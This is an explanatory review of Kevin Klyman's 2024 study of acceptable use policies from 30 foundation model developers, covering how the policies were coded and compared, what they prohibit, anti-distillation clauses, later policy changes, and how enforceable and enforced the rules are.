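# Kevin Klyman's Review of Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models

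## What an acceptable use policy is and how Klyman compared them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples from 2023 and 2024 include OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Such a model can in principle produce almost any kind of content, including illegal or dangerous content, so many developers publish an acceptable use policy, a set of legally binding rules on what users may not do with the model. Some developers give their acceptable use policy another title, such as "usage policy", "usage guidelines" or "prohibited use policy".

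In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and recorded which of 127 uses each developer prohibits. Kevin Klyman was then a researcher at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Other researchers had already drawn up many lists of harms these models might cause. Klyman instead used the companies' own rules as evidence of which risks they wanted to limit, and asked how those rules affect everyone else who builds on or uses the models.

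Acceptable use policies are much older than generative AI. Schools, employers, public libraries and websites use them to tell people what they may do with a computer or network. Klyman finds one of the best parallels to foundation model policies in public libraries' rules for 3D printers, which are also general-purpose machines for making things. Some libraries forbid patrons to print swastikas or ghost guns (untraceable homemade firearms). Both sets of rules concern what the machine produces, whereas older computer policies mostly concern what the user puts in.

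### How a policy becomes binding

A list of forbidden uses on a company's website has no legal force by itself. It binds users once they accept a contract or license that contains it or refers to it. Klyman sorts the documents into three kinds:

- **Terms of service.** The restrictions form part of the general agreement for all of a company's services. Midjourney, Perplexity and Eleven Labs work this way, as do 12 others of the 30.
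- **Model license.** The restrictions form part of the license under which people download and use the model. Five developers do this, including Meta and the research coalition BigScience.
- **Standalone document.** The developer writes a separate policy, and its terms of service or license invoke it. The remaining ten, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose this form.

How a developer releases its model partly determines which kind of document contains its use restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a license distributed with the files is an obvious place for restrictions. People can use a closed model only through a service whose terms they must first accept. Still, several open-weight developers in the sample rely on terms of service.

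Besides listing forbidden uses, a policy typically allows the developer to penalize people who break the rules, such as by limiting their number of queries or banning their accounts. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), since replaced, allowed the company to issue a warning, adjust the safety settings of a customer's product or suspend access. All of these penalties depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so Meta cannot suspend a copy of Llama 2 that somebody is running on their own computer.

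### What an acceptable use policy is not

Developers also steer the use of their models through other documents, and Klyman keeps these apart from acceptable use policies.

A model card is a short description that a developer publishes alongside a model. It usually names intended uses and "out-of-scope" uses, which can look like a list of prohibitions. But a model card is not an enforceable contract, and licenses and terms of service generally do not refer to it, so a user who puts the model to an out-of-scope use is going against the developer's advice but not breaching an agreement.

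A model behavior policy sets out what the model itself should do or refuse, while an acceptable use policy sets rules for the people using it. The two overlap because developers can enforce their rules for users by training the model to refuse forbidden requests. The behavior policy is usually broader. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text.

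Developers distribute models through deployers, such as the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sign private, custom contracts with them that often restrict how the models are used. Since these contracts are not public, outsiders cannot tell how far they tighten or loosen the published rules. Klyman had described a part of this arrangement that outsiders could see in an earlier post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, had to accept a separate license agreement for each model, and those agreements often referred back to the developer's own policy.

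### How the policies enter training

The rules for users also affect how developers build their models. To show this, Klyman quotes three technical documents, each about a different stage of development.

The first stage is the choice of training data. OpenAI reported that it reduced the amount of material in the dataset that violated its usage policies, such as inappropriate erotic content, before training GPT-4. It then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

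Meta's report on Llama 2 concerns a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer uses their judgments to make the preferred kinds more likely. Meta listed the risks it wanted this training to reduce: criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Klyman points out that the list corresponds to the acceptable use policy in Llama 2's license. This suggests that Meta's lawyers and engineers were working from a shared list of risks, though a resemblance between two documents from one company is weaker evidence than OpenAI's direct statement.

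Anthropic used its acceptable use policy in testing Claude 3, measuring how often the model refused harmless requests because it wrongly classed them as violations. The policy was the standard for judging whether a refusal was correct. A vague or very broad clause can therefore affect people who never read the policy, if the developer trains the model to refuse whatever the clause seems to cover.

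### From the transparency index to the paper

Klyman's comparison grew out of a larger project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten leading companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Five of the questions covered usage policies and three covered model behavior policies. All ten companies disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but far fewer explained how they enforced the rules.

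In April 2024 Klyman extended the catalog from ten developers to 30 and published what he called a preliminary analysis, addressed to policymakers and developers, on the Stanford center's website. He published the full paper on October 16, 2024, in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). By then he was also affiliated with Harvard's Belfer Center. He was studying for a joint law and master's degree at Harvard and Stanford. According to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists, he had earlier worked on digital development, privacy and AI risk assessment at Human Rights Watch and two United Nations-linked bodies.

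Klyman co-led the 2023 index and was joint first author of the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 developers reported on their own practices. The enforcement figures in the AIES paper come from that second edition. They are therefore companies' accounts of themselves, collected and scored by a team that included Klyman, and are not an independent check on his conclusions.

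Klyman began a role at Google, one of the companies he studied, in October 2025, a year after the AIES paper appeared. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclosed the move in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team had finalized all scores for that edition before he started, and his co-author Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

### Finding the policies

Because developers keep their rules in different places, Klyman needed a fixed procedure for deciding which document to read. It had four steps:

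1. Compile a list of developers from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalog of foundation models and the organizations behind them.
2. Read the terms of service on each developer's website. If they contain content restrictions that plausibly cover its foundation models, take that portion as the policy.
3. For each remaining developer, read the license of its flagship model, meaning its best-known or most capable one. If the license restricts how people may use the model, take that portion.
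4. For each developer still remaining, look for a separate document, such as usage guidelines, to which the terms or the license refer in a way that makes it binding.

In the April post, Klyman counted a policy only if it applied to foundation models, named prohibited types of content and was part of a license or terms of service. He left out policies that restricted use without mentioning content.

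The order of the search steps matters because, for most developers, Klyman stopped at the first document that fit. DeepSeek had restrictions in both its terms of use and the license for its flagship model, but the paper's table of policies lists only the terms. Klyman read two documents each for Amazon and Mistral because each company's terms explicitly referred to two relevant ones.

The sample covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 18, 2024. Twelve of the developers had released the weights of their flagship models. Nineteen had their headquarters in the United States, three in China, and one each in Canada, France, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. The other two, BigCode and BigScience, were international research coalitions. Twenty of the flagship models produced text; the others produced images, video, audio or more than one kind of output.

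### Coding the policies

Klyman then turned the policies into data by reading every one line by line, twice. On the first pass he listed each distinct prohibited use he found, rather than starting from a ready-made list of harms. On the second pass he checked his coding of every line against the completed list. The second reading is necessary because a category that first appears in the thirtieth policy might also occur in the first.

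Klyman put different actions toward the same thing in one category, so a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became "spam". Klyman assigned a category to a policy only if the policy's language was nearly identical to the category's, and gave each prohibited use one code.

For example, suppose a developer writes, "You may not create, promote or distribute spam, or use the service for phishing or fake product reviews." Suppose also that the finished list contains the five categories below.

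| Category | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 | The clause names it; the three verbs count once |
| Phishing | 1 | The clause names it |
| Fake reviews | 1 | The wording is nearly identical |
| Scams | 0 | Phishing is a kind of scam, but the clause does not use the word |
| Malware | 0 | The clause does not mention it |

Repeating this for all 30 developers and 127 categories produced a table of 3,810 cells, each holding a one or a zero. Klyman put the data on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, under a license that lets anyone reuse them.

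A developer may still forbid a use that is marked zero in this table. All 30 policies forbid users to generate content that breaks the law, and if the invented developer had such a clause, it would very likely forbid scams too. The table also misses similar bans that are worded differently. In a note to the April post, Klyman acknowledged that this leaves many prohibitions uncounted, and described the exercise as largely an effort to capture developers' own language. The method works well for comparing how companies name and divide up risks. It is less precise about what would get a user into trouble, and it probably makes the policies look more different than they are in substance.

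Recording policies as ones and zeros also leaves out the conditions attached to a restriction. Anthropic let businesses use its models when giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed the content and the business disclosed its use of AI. Klyman reasonably counts Anthropic among the developers that restrict legal and financial advice, but a reader who sees only the count could mistake the restriction for a ban.

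Klyman is the sole author, and neither the paper nor the description of the data on GitHub reports a second coder or a rate of agreement between coders. For the 2023 index, two researchers scored each item independently. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the two agreed 85.2 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A similar check would have been useful for the policies, because deciding whether two phrases are "nearly identical" takes judgment.

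Small differences among Klyman's counts are signs of that judgment. Klyman lists 128 categories on GitHub and calls them nonexhaustive, while the paper has 127. The April post names six developers that explicitly prohibit weapons-related content, and the paper adds Amazon as a seventh. Differences this small don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two between developers.

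### What the comparison leaves out

The sample contains only developers with a policy. Ecosystem Graphs listed more than 75 developers at the time, and many had no policy. Klyman gives seven examples of models without one, including xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2, and suggests several reasons. Some developers meant their models for research and did not want to discourage people from testing them for weaknesses, while others may have released theirs in a hurry.

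Three of those seven models came from Meta, Databricks and Mistral, which are also among the 30 developers. Mistral's terms restricted what customers could do through its own service, but it released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard license with no use restrictions. A developer can therefore appear in the table even if its rules don't cover every model it has released, or every way of obtaining one.

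The comparison also leaves out private contracts. A weapons manufacturer, for instance, might negotiate permission for something that a developer's public policy forbids, without regulators or the public knowing. Nor does the coding measure enforcement. A 1 means that a developer wrote down a prohibition, whether or not it ever acted on it. Several policies also changed significantly while Klyman was still writing the April post.

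## What the policies prohibit and how much they differ

### Common and rare bans

The most common explicit bans concern deception, abuse and harm to particular people. Of the 30 policies Klyman reviewed, 26 explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 explicitly banned harassment or abuse. Explicit bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children (including child sexual abuse material) each appeared in 21. Far fewer developers explicitly banned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4).

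Nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney, banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying material. Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only four developers explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders. Some bans relate to a developer's product or country. Eleven Labs, which makes synthetic voices, banned tricking people into revealing their passwords. Baidu and DeepSeek banned "subverting state power" and "overthrowing the socialist system", wording that Klyman traces to Chinese regulatory guidance.

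The number of prohibited use categories also varied widely. These are the longest and shortest lists that he reports in each group:

| Closed developers | Categories | Open-weight developers | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69 | Stability AI | 44 |
| Cohere | 46 | Meta | 44 |
| OpenAI | 46 | Mistral | 38 |
| Reka | 15 | 01.ai | 11 |
| Writer | 14 | Together | 7 |
| Perplexity | 12 | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | 6 |

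A policy that lists more prohibited categories is not necessarily stricter. Over 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, such as fraud, malware and defamation, so a developer that lists these separately gets a higher count than one that relies on a general ban on illegal content. The count also doesn't reflect how broad each ban is. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned all misinformation, while TII banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm, yet each ban counts as one category. Together listed only seven categories but had a broad ban on sexual content, while Meta listed 44 but banned only sexual content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

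The same problem affects an inference Klyman draws from the totals. More developers name misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and he takes this as a sign that some respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. But child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the nine developers that don't name it still ban it through their clauses on illegal content. Most misinformation is lawful, so a developer has to name it to ban it. More developers could therefore name misinformation even if all of them cared more about preventing child abuse.

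Comparing harms with a similar legal status would be fairer. Content that encourages anorexia, like misinformation, is mostly lawful, but only four developers explicitly banned it, compared with 26 for misinformation. That gap fits Klyman's explanation better, although eating disorders are a much narrower subject. Reputation may well have influenced the policies, but the fact that more developers banned misinformation than child abuse is poor evidence that it did.

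### Open-weight and closed developers

Open-weight developers had 24.5 categories on average and closed developers 20. This is surprising at first, because a developer that gives its model away has less control over what people do with it. Klyman suggests three reasons:

- Open-weight developers often use a Responsible AI License, a standardized license for openly released models that includes a list of banned uses.
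- The sample may be skewed. More closed developers have a policy at all, including small companies without large legal teams, while many open-weight developers have none and so don't enter the average.
- Open-weight developers often cannot enforce their rules against individual users, so adding another ban may cost them little.

Standardized licenses cannot explain the longest lists, since Stability AI, Meta and Mistral all used their own documents. The cost explanation is plausible, but the paper has no evidence on why developers added particular bans.

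The gap between the averages may also be too small to need much explanation. It is 4.5 categories, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts spread around their average, is 15.1 for closed developers and 13.5 for open-weight ones. The closed average also looks slightly too low. If Reka, Writer and Perplexity have the three shortest lists among the 18 closed developers, the other counts in the paper imply an average of at least 21, which would narrow the gap.

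### How similar the policies are

To compare policies in pairs, Klyman used the simple matching coefficient, the share of all 127 categories on which two policies agree. Two policies agree on a category if both ban it or if neither mentions it:

coefficient = (categories both ban + categories neither mentions) ÷ 127

Most categories are missing from most policies, so two short policies get a high similarity score almost regardless of what they prohibit. TII's policy has 6 categories and Together's has 7. If they had no ban in common, they would disagree on 13 categories and agree on the 114 that neither mentions, for a score of 114/127, or about 0.90. Klyman lists these two among the highly similar policies, but a single shared ban would raise their score to 0.91.

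Long policies have the opposite problem. Anthropic's policy has 69 categories and Cohere's has 46. Even if Anthropic banned everything on Cohere's list, it would have 23 bans that Cohere lacks, so their score could not exceed 104/127, or 0.82. If Cohere had picked its 46 categories at random, about 25 would match Anthropic's (46 × 69 ÷ 127), for a score of about 0.49. The reported score is below 0.6, so the two policies share at most 32 bans.

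| Pair | Bans in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TII and Together | 0 (hypothetical) | 0.90 |
| TII and Together | 1 (hypothetical) | 0.91 |
| Anthropic and Cohere | 46 (the maximum) | 0.82 |
| Anthropic and Cohere | 32 (the most that fits the reported score) | just under 0.60 |
| Anthropic and Cohere | 25 (expected by chance) | 0.49 |

Anthropic's and Cohere's lists of bans differ in content as well as length. At least 14 of Cohere's bans have no counterpart in the coding of Anthropic's policy, and at least 37 of Anthropic's have none in the coding of Cohere's. Some of these may be similar rules in different words.

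A low score is much less informative when one of the policies is short. Anthropic cannot reach 0.6 with any developer that has 18 or fewer categories, even if it bans everything on that developer's list. Klyman acknowledges that Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI are the least similar to the other developers partly because they have the most bans. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of bans found in both policies by the number found in either, would have avoided this problem because it leaves out categories that neither policy mentions. Anthropic and Cohere would score at most 0.39, and TII and Together would score zero if they had no bans in common.

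### What this means for fragmentation

Klyman argues that such differences may fragment the AI supply chain, because a company that offers many models has to deal with many sets of rules. His example is Amazon's cloud service, which distributed models from seven of the developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 with each of the other six. The lists from Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI are long enough to allow a much higher score, so their low scores are good evidence that their wording differs from Anthropic's. A single policy covering every explicit ban in just Anthropic's and Cohere's lists would need at least 83 of the 127 categories.

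That number probably overstates the burden in practice. If one developer bans phishing by name and another relies on its clause against illegal content, a cloud provider can apply the same rule to both. The harder cases are lawful uses that some developers allow and others forbid. In April 2024, a political consultant writing campaign material on Amazon's cloud would have faced a specific ban on political content when using models from Anthropic, Cohere or Stability AI, but not when using Meta's.

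Users face a similar problem when they use a voice assistant, a search engine's summaries and a chatbot on the same day, each with different rules. Klyman expects this to lead to accidental misuse. He also points out that nobody has settled which rules apply when a developer merges two models, or trains one model on the outputs of another with a different policy. These concerns are reasonable, but he gives no cases in which the differences led to misuse.

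The most similar policies suggest that rules converge when developers use the same type of license or borrow from the same guidance. The policies of BigCode and BigScience, which both use Responsible AI Licenses, have similarity scores above 0.9 with each other and with Databricks' policy. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies are also very similar, and both took wording from the same Chinese guidance.

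### Clauses that protect the developer's business

Developers also use these policies to protect themselves from competitors. Six (Adept, Adobe, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and Runway) banned training other AI models on their model's outputs, a practice often called model scraping or distillation. Another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service. Klyman treats this ban as covering model scraping, although it would not obviously stop a company from training a small model for internal use. The remaining eight, including Mistral and Stability AI, had no explicit ban of this kind.

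Some developers put related restrictions in their licenses. In his April 2024 post, Klyman noted that TII's license for Falcon 180B forbade users from hosting the model behind an API, an interface that lets other programs use it. Alibaba Cloud had no acceptable use policy for its Qwen-VL model, but the model's license banned model scraping and restricted use by companies with over 100 million users.

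Klyman argues that bans on using a model's outputs to train other models concentrate the market. If most developers impose such bans, fewer datasets of outputs are available, and each developer faces less competition from models trained on its own outputs. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many datasets or competing models the bans have prevented.

Meta relaxed its ban in July 2024 by changing its license to let users train and improve other AI models with outputs from Llama 3.1. Klyman suggests that Meta may have wanted to gain market share. If so, competition between developers can also weaken these restrictions.

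OpenAI has since made its restriction much more detailed. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid users from supplying training material for models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's. The ban covers labels, rankings, rewards, training tasks and model-generated text, and applies even to people who don't train the resulting model themselves. Research, evaluation and benchmarking remain allowed within these limits.

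OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, because training on its models' outputs can transfer their capabilities without their safeguards. That risk is real, but the rule covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products. It would not cover a dangerous model that did not compete with them, so the wording fits a commercial purpose better than a safety one. Anthropic's broader rule requires users to get its permission before training any AI model on Claude's outputs.

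Other restrictions can exclude whole industries. In 2024, AI21 Labs forbade users to post its model's text automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see it, and four other developers banned automated posting. Klyman writes that such rules shut out content farms, which publish large volumes of text produced at low cost, and that other restrictions shut out weapons manufacturers, spyware companies and firms that give legal or medical advice. Anthropic now states that its policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry" and that permission depends on how a customer uses the product.

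### A comparison from November 2025

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) later used a coarser method to compare a smaller group of five companies, based on terms collected in November 2025. The researchers started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, checked those of DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI against them, and sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

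Anthropic's full score partly reflects the method, because the researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the other differences, since a policy counted as covering a subject if it had any rule on it. All five providers banned illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, endangering children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a rule against developing weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google banned spreading misinformation, while DeepSeek and xAI did not. Bans on endangering children were therefore more common in this group than bans on misinformation, the reverse of what Klyman found, though five providers are too few to show a trend.

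Davidson and colleagues describe Google's rules as broad and vague, with few specific clauses in each category. Klyman had put Google among the developers with the most prohibited uses, but he coded an older version of its policy. Google rewrote the policy in December 2024 and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had simplified the language without adding new policies or changing enforcement. A recount of explicit bans could therefore give a different number even if Google meant to forbid the same things. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still carried the December 2024 date in August 2026.

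### Politics, medical advice and weapons since 2024

Davidson and colleagues write that terms typically become stricter over time. On the three subjects where Klyman found some of the clearest gaps, some changes have made terms stricter and others have loosened them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both banned political content in 2024, but their policies now differ. OpenAI still prohibits lobbying and political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic replaced its general ban in 2025 with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the policy's November 12, 2026 version also dropped a ban on using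 personal data to target individual voters. Anthropic still prohibits false claims about candidates or voting, fake endorsements and attempts to suppress turnout.

Klyman recorded no ban on campaigning for Google. Davidson and colleagues do list Google as having a rule against undermining democratic processes, but that category is broader, and a company can have such a rule without banning ordinary campaign work.

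OpenAI's rules on medical advice have become more precise about who must follow them. In October 2025, its *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. According to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, users could still ask OpenAI's tools medical questions, and the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. The current version applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, not to a person asking ChatGPT about their own symptoms.

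The narrower wording also fits OpenAI's business better. Davidson and colleagues point out that the company's service terms prohibit use for diagnosis or treatment, yet in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions every week.

Anthropic still attaches conditions to medical uses. Its 2025 *Usage Policy update* limited its requirements for high-risk uses to outputs that reach consumers, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) replaced these requirements with a more detailed set. If a business uses Claude to diagnose someone or recommend a treatment, a qualified person must review the result first, and the patient must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic exempts general health information and explanations of a diagnosis that a professional has already given. Davidson and colleagues found a clause on professional advice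 in Google's wider API terms but none in its generative AI policy.

Anthropic has tightened its weapons policy. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company extended its ban to weapons software, components and armed drones after finding several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software. OpenAI prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. Both companies can agree to different terms with particular government customers.

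More policies now mention some subjects that few covered in 2024. In Klyman's data, four developers named eating disorders in their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them, but both now name the subject. Davidson and colleagues found no clause in Anthropic's terms specifically about non-consensual intimate images of adults, but Anthropic has since added one.

However, a new section does not always add a new ban. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts, fake reviews and networks of websites built to mislead search engines and AI systems. Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it already prohibited running networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but had scattered the rules across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

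## How the policies are enforced and what is publicly known

A developer's ability to enforce its policy depends mostly on how people access the model. The developer has the most control over its own service, less over a deployer's service, and almost none over downloaded copies.

### On the developer's own service

A company that runs its own service can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. Wan and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its process from the GPT-4 system card, a technical report on the model's risks and safeguards. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) flagged content that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material. If a user repeatedly asked for forbidden content, OpenAI could warn them, suspend their account temporarily or, in severe cases, ban them. It also investigated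 unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

Developers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests, but these refusals cover only part of the rules. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, even though the developers' terms ruled out using them for professional advice. Some of this gap may be deliberate, because several developers allow such advice under conditions that a model can't check, such as review by a qualified person. Klyman suggests that gaps like this can also arise when few developers ban a use, because they then have less incentive to train models to refuse it and less data for building a filter.

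Other rules depend on what the user intends. A phishing email can look identical to an ordinary one, so a developer often can't tell from the text alone whether the user is breaking the rules. The developer may have to examine how an account is used over time, which can mean reading confidential material. Users can also get around technical safeguards, on closed models as well as open-weight ones. In October 2024, OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT that didn't require a login, so it had no account to suspend if a visitor broke the rules.

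When Klyman wrote, most governments left enforcement to the companies. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but didn't require them to enforce those policies. China's interim measures of July 2023 did require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

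### Through a deployer

When a customer uses a model through a cloud service, both the deployer's and the developer's policies may apply. Klyman doubts that a deployer would have the expertise to apply a developer's rules where they are stricter than its own. The deployer would also need separate systems to enforce the different policies of the models it offers. Tools for filtering particular kinds of prompts and answers existed, but he found little evidence that deployers were using them to enforce developers' policies.

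A deployer could instead write one policy for all its models that bans everything any of its partners forbids. Anthropic's rules could then prevent a customer from using Meta's model in a way that Meta allows.

A developer may know little about how its models are used on another company's platform. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. The deployer is therefore in a better position than the developer to see violations of the developer's policy. The unpublished contracts between them may settle which one has to act.

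Websites that host models for download have similar difficulties. Klyman cites research finding that Hugging Face and GitHub struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions.

### For downloaded weights

If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer never receives their requests and so can't review them. The same is true if another company hosts the model, unless that company agrees to share usage data.

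The number of copies and modified versions makes enforcement harder. Research that Klyman cites found more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face under Meta's Llama 2 license. To enforce its policy thoroughly, Meta would have to find out how people use each of these models without access to their requests. The license can also be replaced or omitted. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses, and they show a Hugging Face page for one of Stability AI's image models that didn't link to any terms, although Stability AI itself operated the page's interface.

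Developers may still hear about misuse from victims, journalists or the police, but their main remaining option is then legal action.

### Whether a court would uphold the terms

Legal action may not work either. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined how a developer could sue under American law and concluded that many of the terms may be unenforceable.

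The first difficulty with enforcement is that copyright may not cover model weights. An open-source license gives people permission to copy a work on certain conditions. If they break the conditions, they lose that permission and the owner can sue them for infringement, but only if copyright protects the work. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, are probably a functional product that copyright doesn't cover. Klyman treats the question as unsettled. Companies have an even weaker claim to their models' outputs, since most disclaim ownership of them and the US Copyright Office has so far concluded that works without a human author can't have copyright.

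A developer without a copyright could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ann downloads a model whose license forbids election disinformation and gives a copy to Ben, who uses it to produce some. The developer has no contract with Ben, and it may have no claim against Ann either, because open-weight licenses generally allow sharing. Klyman cites a related argument that Responsible AI Licenses don't oblige Ann to enforce the restrictions against Ben and don't let the developer sue him.

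Users of a closed service are more likely to have agreed to its terms, but federal copyright law can override a contract claim that asserts essentially the same rights as copyright. This can happen even when the material has no copyright, because the rule is partly meant to keep such material free for anyone to use. American courts disagree on how broadly the rule applies. The federal appeals court in Chicago has upheld a contract that restricted commercial use of a database, while the one in New York refused to let Genius, a song lyrics website, enforce its terms against Google for copying text that Genius didn't own.

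Henderson and Lemley therefore expect different clauses to fare differently:

- **Bans on training competing models** are the least likely to survive. They restrict copying of outputs that the company probably doesn't own, which closely resembles the Genius case, and they may also conflict with competition law.
- **Bans on harmful uses** have a better chance, especially if they are specific. If a group used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, OpenAI could argue that it was suing over the deception and the damage to its business, and not over copying.

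Developers can get little help from other laws in enforcing their policies. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against hacking, so breaking a website's terms of service is no longer enough to violate it. The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't count as circumventing a copyright protection.

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms. They see this as a sign that the companies know how weak their case is. They also point out that winning could hurt developers, who train their models on material from websites whose terms may forbid it. A ruling that strengthened terms of use would help those websites sue the developers.

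Both explanations are plausible, but the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence for either. Anonymous users are hard to find, many couldn't pay substantial damages, and closing an account is much cheaper than suing. The legal analysis is more convincing, although it is a prediction about how American courts would rule. The article also acknowledges that some terms could be enforceable against users who agreed to them.

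Public authorities can act where a developer has not. Almost all licenses for open image models contain terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but Henderson and Lemley know of no developer that has sued anyone for making them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The city sued under California's business law, so it didn't need to show that anyone had broken a model license.

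California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licenses. Developers covered by the Act must require licensees to preserve a feature that marks content as AI-generated, and must revoke a license within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the license has no legal force. But the Act also requires licensees to stop using the system once the developer revokes the license, so the state might be able to enforce that duty even if the developer could not.

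### Compliance without lawsuits

Klyman accepts most of these legal doubts but argues that the policies can still work. Companies are cautious about legal risk and will probably follow a license even if it may not be legally enforceable. Most individual users have no interest in generating prohibited content.

Henderson and Lemley agree in part. They say a company may prefer to avoid a long lawsuit even if it expects to win, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it.

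The argument about companies is the stronger of the two. A business with lawyers and a reputation to protect has a reason to change its plans to comply with a license. But if most individuals never wanted to produce the forbidden content, their compliance is weak evidence that the policy works. People who deliberately misuse a model are the least likely to be deterred by a contract that nobody has tried to enforce in court. Neither article measures how often companies or individuals comply.

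### What companies disclose about enforcement

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main public comparison of how openly companies describe their enforcement. In 2023, three of the ten companies it assessed disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two disclosed whether they justified enforcement decisions to users. Klyman reports that of the 14 companies in the May 2024 edition, ten disclosed some details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they justified their decisions.

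Part of this increase came from the switch to reports written by the companies, which could include previously unpublished information. The group of companies also changed. The higher numbers are good evidence that companies explained more, but not that they enforced their policies more.

Google disclosed in 2024 that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. This could mean that the policy had little practical effect, or that Google acted against violators under the other terms for its services.

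The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, which scored an average of 69 percent on acceptable use policies. This average can't be compared directly with the earlier results. Bommasani and colleagues raised the standard for several questions across the index, and Wan and colleagues explain that new questions on how often companies enforce their policies and how the rules vary by region replaced those on justifications and appeals. The 2025 scores therefore don't show how many companies let users appeal.

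The average also overstates how open companies were about enforcement. Each of the five questions was worth 20 percentage points, and two were only about who may use the model and for what. All 13 companies earned the points for both, so each scored at least 40 percent regardless of what it disclosed about enforcement. The other three questions were about how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether its rules differ by region.

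| Points out of 3 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 3 | Anthropic |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| 1 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| 0 | Meta |

Together, the companies earned 19 of 39 possible points on these questions, or 49 percent. At most six of them adequately disclosed both how they enforced their rules and how often. Anthropic did, while Meta disclosed neither.

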